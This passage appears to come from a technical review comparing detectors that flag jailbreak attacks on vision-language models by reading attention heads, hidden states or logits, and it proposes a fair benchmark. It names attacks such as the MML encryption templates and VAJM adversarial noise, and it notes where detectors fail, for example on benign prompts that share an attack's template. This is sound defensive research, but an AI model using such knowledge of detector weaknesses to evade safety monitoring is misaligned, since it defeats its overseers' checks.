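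Even MM-Vet2 is a mild test, because it lacks the kind of harmless requests found in VSCBench, which resemble harmful ones. The results for the MML attack suggest why these matter. Its 400 requests differ in content, yet their errors on LLaVA all lie between 0.443 and 0.536, with a standard deviation of 0.014, compared with 0.085 to 0.238 for the other attacks. The detector probably responds to the encryption template that all the MML prompts share. If so, a harmless request in the same template would score just as high, but Liang and colleagues include no such prompts.

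The choice of benign data affected the detectors differently. HiddenDetect's average on Qwen2.5-VL rose from 0.676 to 0.816 with MM-Vet2. It scored 0.337 on MML with SEED-Bench, so it usually ranked attacks below benign prompts. GradSafe beat Learning to Detect on MML in all three models when the benign prompts came from MM-Vet2.

The HiddenDetect figures come from the setup of a rival team, Liang and colleagues, who used only layer 24 for Qwen2.5-VL and only layer 26 for CogVLM. The area under a curve with one point is zero, so they must have scored these models another way, perhaps with the simple sum from Jiang and colleagues' ablation.

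### Raw activations joined across layers

To test whether the probes were necessary, Liang and colleagues removed them and gave the auto-encoder the joined hidden states of all layers. The average AUROC fell to between 0.151 and 0.483 across the three models, worse than guessing in every case.

This result is little evidence about layer probes. The auto-encoder in this experiment was trained only on safe prompts, and it had to learn to rebuild more than 100,000 numbers per prompt from a few hundred examples. Most of those numbers vary with the topic and the picture, which have nothing to do with harm. An AUROC of 0.151 means that benign test prompts had larger reconstruction errors than attacks in about 85% of benign-attack pairs, possibly because attacks often share a template, which makes them easier to rebuild than varied questions about photographs. The individual layer probes suggest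 that a logistic regression trained with labels on the same joined activations might do well, but Liang and colleagues don't report that test.

A second variant kept the probes but dropped the auto-encoder, and had an AUROC between 0.710 and 0.879. It flagged a prompt if the probability at any layer exceeded the highest value among the safe validation prompts. If the AUROC was computed from this yes-or-no flag, it equals the average of the share of attacks flagged and the share of benign prompts let through. In that case, a variant that caught every attack would have had false-alarm rates between 24% and 58%. Flagging a prompt because of one layer out of about 30 is bound to raise many false alarms. Averaging the layers' probabilities would be a fairer baseline, and without that comparison it is uncertain how much the auto-encoder contributes.

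### Why the scores can't rank the detectors

The three detectors come from three studies that differ in almost everything that affects a score.

| | SAHs | HiddenDetect | Learning to Detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT4-7B, Qwen-VL-Chat | LLaVA-1.6-7B, CogVLM, Qwen-VL-Chat | LLaVA-1.6-7B, CogVLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| Harmful test prompts | MM-SafetyBench, VLGuard, VLSafe, two pixel-noise sets | XSTest, written instructions as text and as pictures, MM-SafetyBench | Five attacks |
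| Benign test prompts | Mostly in the same format as the harmful ones | MM-Vet for the image tests | SEED-Bench or MM-Vet2 |
| Labelled prompts | From the tested benchmark, except in transfer tests | Twelve, to choose layers | From unrelated datasets, without attacks |
| Main metrics | Attack success, pass rate and accuracy | AUROC | AUROC |

The tests of SAHs and HiddenDetect share only one model, Qwen-VL-Chat, and one source of harmful prompts, MM-SafetyBench. HiddenDetect has an AUROC of 0.764 on this pair. Zheng and colleagues don't report an AUROC for SAHs. When it used SAHs, Qwen-VL-Chat refused 96.54% of harmful prompts and answered 96.49% of benign ones. If these rates are close to the detector's own, its AUROC is at least their product, 0.93, because every harmful prompt that it flags scores above every benign prompt that it passes.

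Most of this large gap could come from the training labels. Zheng and colleagues trained SAHs on MM-SafetyBench, while HiddenDetect used only a couple of prompts in that format to choose layers. The benign prompts also differed.

Learning to Detect and SAHs overlap in one kind of attack, since the VAJM noise and the ADV-64 images follow the same published recipe. Learning to Detect scored 1.0000 on VAJM with SEED-Bench prompts, and SAHs cut successful ADV-64 attacks to 1.29%. But Zheng and colleagues trained on images of this kind, while Learning to Detect did not. On the other hand, the benign prompts for ADV-64 were the original photographs, which are much closer to the attacked images than SEED-Bench questions are.

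### The closest direct comparisons

*Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* includes the only relevant test of heads against layers on the same data, though it used no harmful prompts. It compared a vote among 20 selected heads with features from two selected layers, using LLaVA-OneVision-7B and about 20 examples per class.

| Task | 20 heads (%) | 2 layers (%) |
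|---|---|---|
| Detecting false claims about images | 80.8 | 79.0 |
| Groups of questions about similar images | 35.1 | 28.4 |
| Classifying satellite images | 86.7 | 81.8 |

Detectors that read the selected heads scored higher than detectors that read whole layers on all three tasks. The difference was only 1.8 points on the false-claim test, which comes closest to a safety task. The larger differences on the other two tasks are better evidence for the heads' advantage. The head detectors also used fewer input values, 2,560 against 7,168 if the layer features are hidden states.

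The heads' advantage may come from voting. Twenty separate classifiers can outvote a few that are wrong, whereas Mitra and colleagues describe the layer features as concatenated, which suggests a single classifier. The type of classifier also matters. When they kept the same heads but used a nearest-neighbour rule instead of comparing with class averages, accuracy on the false-claim test fell from 80.8% to 53.0%. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same classifier for heads and layers.

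Mitra and colleagues tested their heads on VLGuard and got 94.3% accuracy on LLaVA-OneVision-7B and 96.0% on Qwen2-VL-7B, compared with 90.0% and 87.7% from fine-tuning the models on the same examples. They report no VLGuard result for a detector that reads whole layers. *Granite Vision* compares its selected heads only with the model's own answers. Zheng and colleagues compared theirs with random heads and with the vision encoder, but not with a hidden state.

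Zhao and colleagues compared hidden states with the logits for the first word. The model computes these logits by multiplying the last layer's normalised hidden state by a fixed matrix, so any linear probe on the 32,000 logits is equivalent to a linear probe on the 4,096 numbers in that state.

Zhao and colleagues trained a probe on each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Probes on middle layers matched or beat the logit probe, and those on the last few layers did slightly worse. However, the hidden states came from one position later than the logits, after the model had produced its first word. A detector that reads only the end of the network may miss part of the signal, which is one reason to search all layers for heads or hidden states.

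Zhao and colleagues' logit probe allows a rough comparison with safety heads, because both studies used LLaVA-1.5-7B, the combined pictures of MM-SafetyBench and benign prompts from the same pipeline. The logit probe reached 90.1% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.970, and the classifier on safety heads reached 95.4% accuracy. A gap of five points on several thousand prompts is too large to be sampling error, but it could come from the training data. Zhao and colleagues used 130 harmful prompts, 90 matched safe ones and 1,000 ordinary ones, while Zheng and colleagues used 232 harmful prompts for their search and seem to have trained on matched pairs. A probe that learns mainly from ordinary safe prompts can put its boundary in the wrong place for matched ones.

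### Data, speed and access

The detectors need very different amounts of labelled data, from 12 prompts for choosing HiddenDetect's layers to 1,220 for the probe on first logits.

| Detector | Labelled prompts | Needs access to |
|---|---|---|
| SAHs | 232 harmful prompts, presumably with as many benign ones | Outputs of individual heads |
| Sparse attention vectors | About 20 per class | Outputs of individual heads |
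| Probe on first logits | 130 harmful, 1,090 safe | Full logits |
| HiddenDetect | 12, plus toxic prompts for the word list | Hidden states and the vocabulary matrix |
| Learning to Detect | 200 pairs and 400 safe prompts, including validation | Hidden states of all layers |

Learning to Detect takes its labels from two existing datasets, AdvBench and GQA, so a developer could train it on a new model without collecting any attacks. Fitting the probes took 12 seconds, and fitting the auto-encoder took 2 seconds. SAHs can also transfer to datasets that supplied no training examples, but with some loss of accuracy.

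Liang and colleagues measured 0.25 seconds per prompt for their detector and 0.67 seconds for HiddenDetect, both on LLaVA-1.6-7B. Zheng and colleagues report 0.07 seconds for the logistic regression on safety heads, but they used a different GPU and model, and it isn't clear how much of the forward pass that figure includes.

In principle all three should take nearly the same time. Running a 7-billion-parameter model on a prompt of about 640 tokens takes roughly 4.5 trillion multiplications. A classifier on 32 heads adds about 4,000, and the layer probes of Learning to Detect add about 131,000. HiddenDetect adds the most, 1.8 billion or 0.04% of the total, because it scores all 32,000 words in the vocabulary at each of 14 layers. The measured differences must come mainly from how the teams wrote their code.

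All of these methods need access to a model's internals, which most users of commercial models don't have. Mitra and colleagues note that theirs can't run directly on closed models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. The provider of such a model could use any of these methods.

For open models, common software libraries return hidden states and logits on request. Reading head outputs usually requires a small change to the attention code, because the model merges them before passing the result on. A logit probe depends least on a model's internal structure.

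### A fair test

A direct comparison would record head outputs and hidden states in the same forward pass, at the last prompt token, and train every detector on the same labelled prompts. Researchers would need LLaVA-1.5-7B for continuity with Zheng and colleagues' results and at least one recent model, such as Qwen3-VL-8B. They would compare these readouts, using logistic regression with the same settings for each of the first five:

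- 32 safety heads from the few-example search
- 32 random heads from the same layers
- all 32 heads of the best single layer
- the hidden state of the best single layer
- the hidden states of all layers, joined
- the average of one probe per layer
- HiddenDetect and Learning to Detect in their published forms
- a text classifier on the question alone

The safety heads, the random heads, the heads of one layer and the single hidden state all contain 4,096 numbers in LLaVA-1.5-7B, so size can't explain differences in their results. The heads of one layer and the hidden state differ only in what earlier layers and the feed-forward block contribute, so comparing them directly tests whether those contributions mask the heads' signal.

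Heads or layers need to be selected on separate validation data, because luck inflates the best score more when the pool is larger. On 464 prompts, the best of 1,024 heads would score about 7.5 points above chance by luck alone, and the best of 32 layers about 4.8 points above.

The comparison should vary the number of training examples, for example from 2 to 2,000, because if the masking argument is right, heads should have their greatest advantage over whole layers when labels are scarce. The test prompts should include attacks that no detector was trained on, harmless requests in the same templates as the attacks, and pairs like those in VSCBench, where the wording alone doesn't reveal the label.

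For each detector, researchers would report the AUROC and the share of attacks it catches when its threshold is set to flag 1% or 0.1% of prompts in a separate benign dataset. The 0.1% rate requires a large benign test set, because even 10,000 prompts would produce only about 10 false alarms, with a standard error of about 3.

Collecting the head outputs and hidden states takes modest time and storage. At a quarter of a second per prompt, 10,000 forward passes take about 42 minutes. Each prompt produces roughly 262,000 numbers, which at 16 bits per number comes to about 5 gigabytes for all 10,000 prompts.

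| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Heads win at every training size | Adding the components together hides part of the signal |
| Heads win only with few examples | Choosing heads saves labels but adds no information |
| Heads and layers score the same | A probe on a hidden state is the simpler choice |
| Layers win | Feed-forward blocks or many weak heads carry part of the signal |
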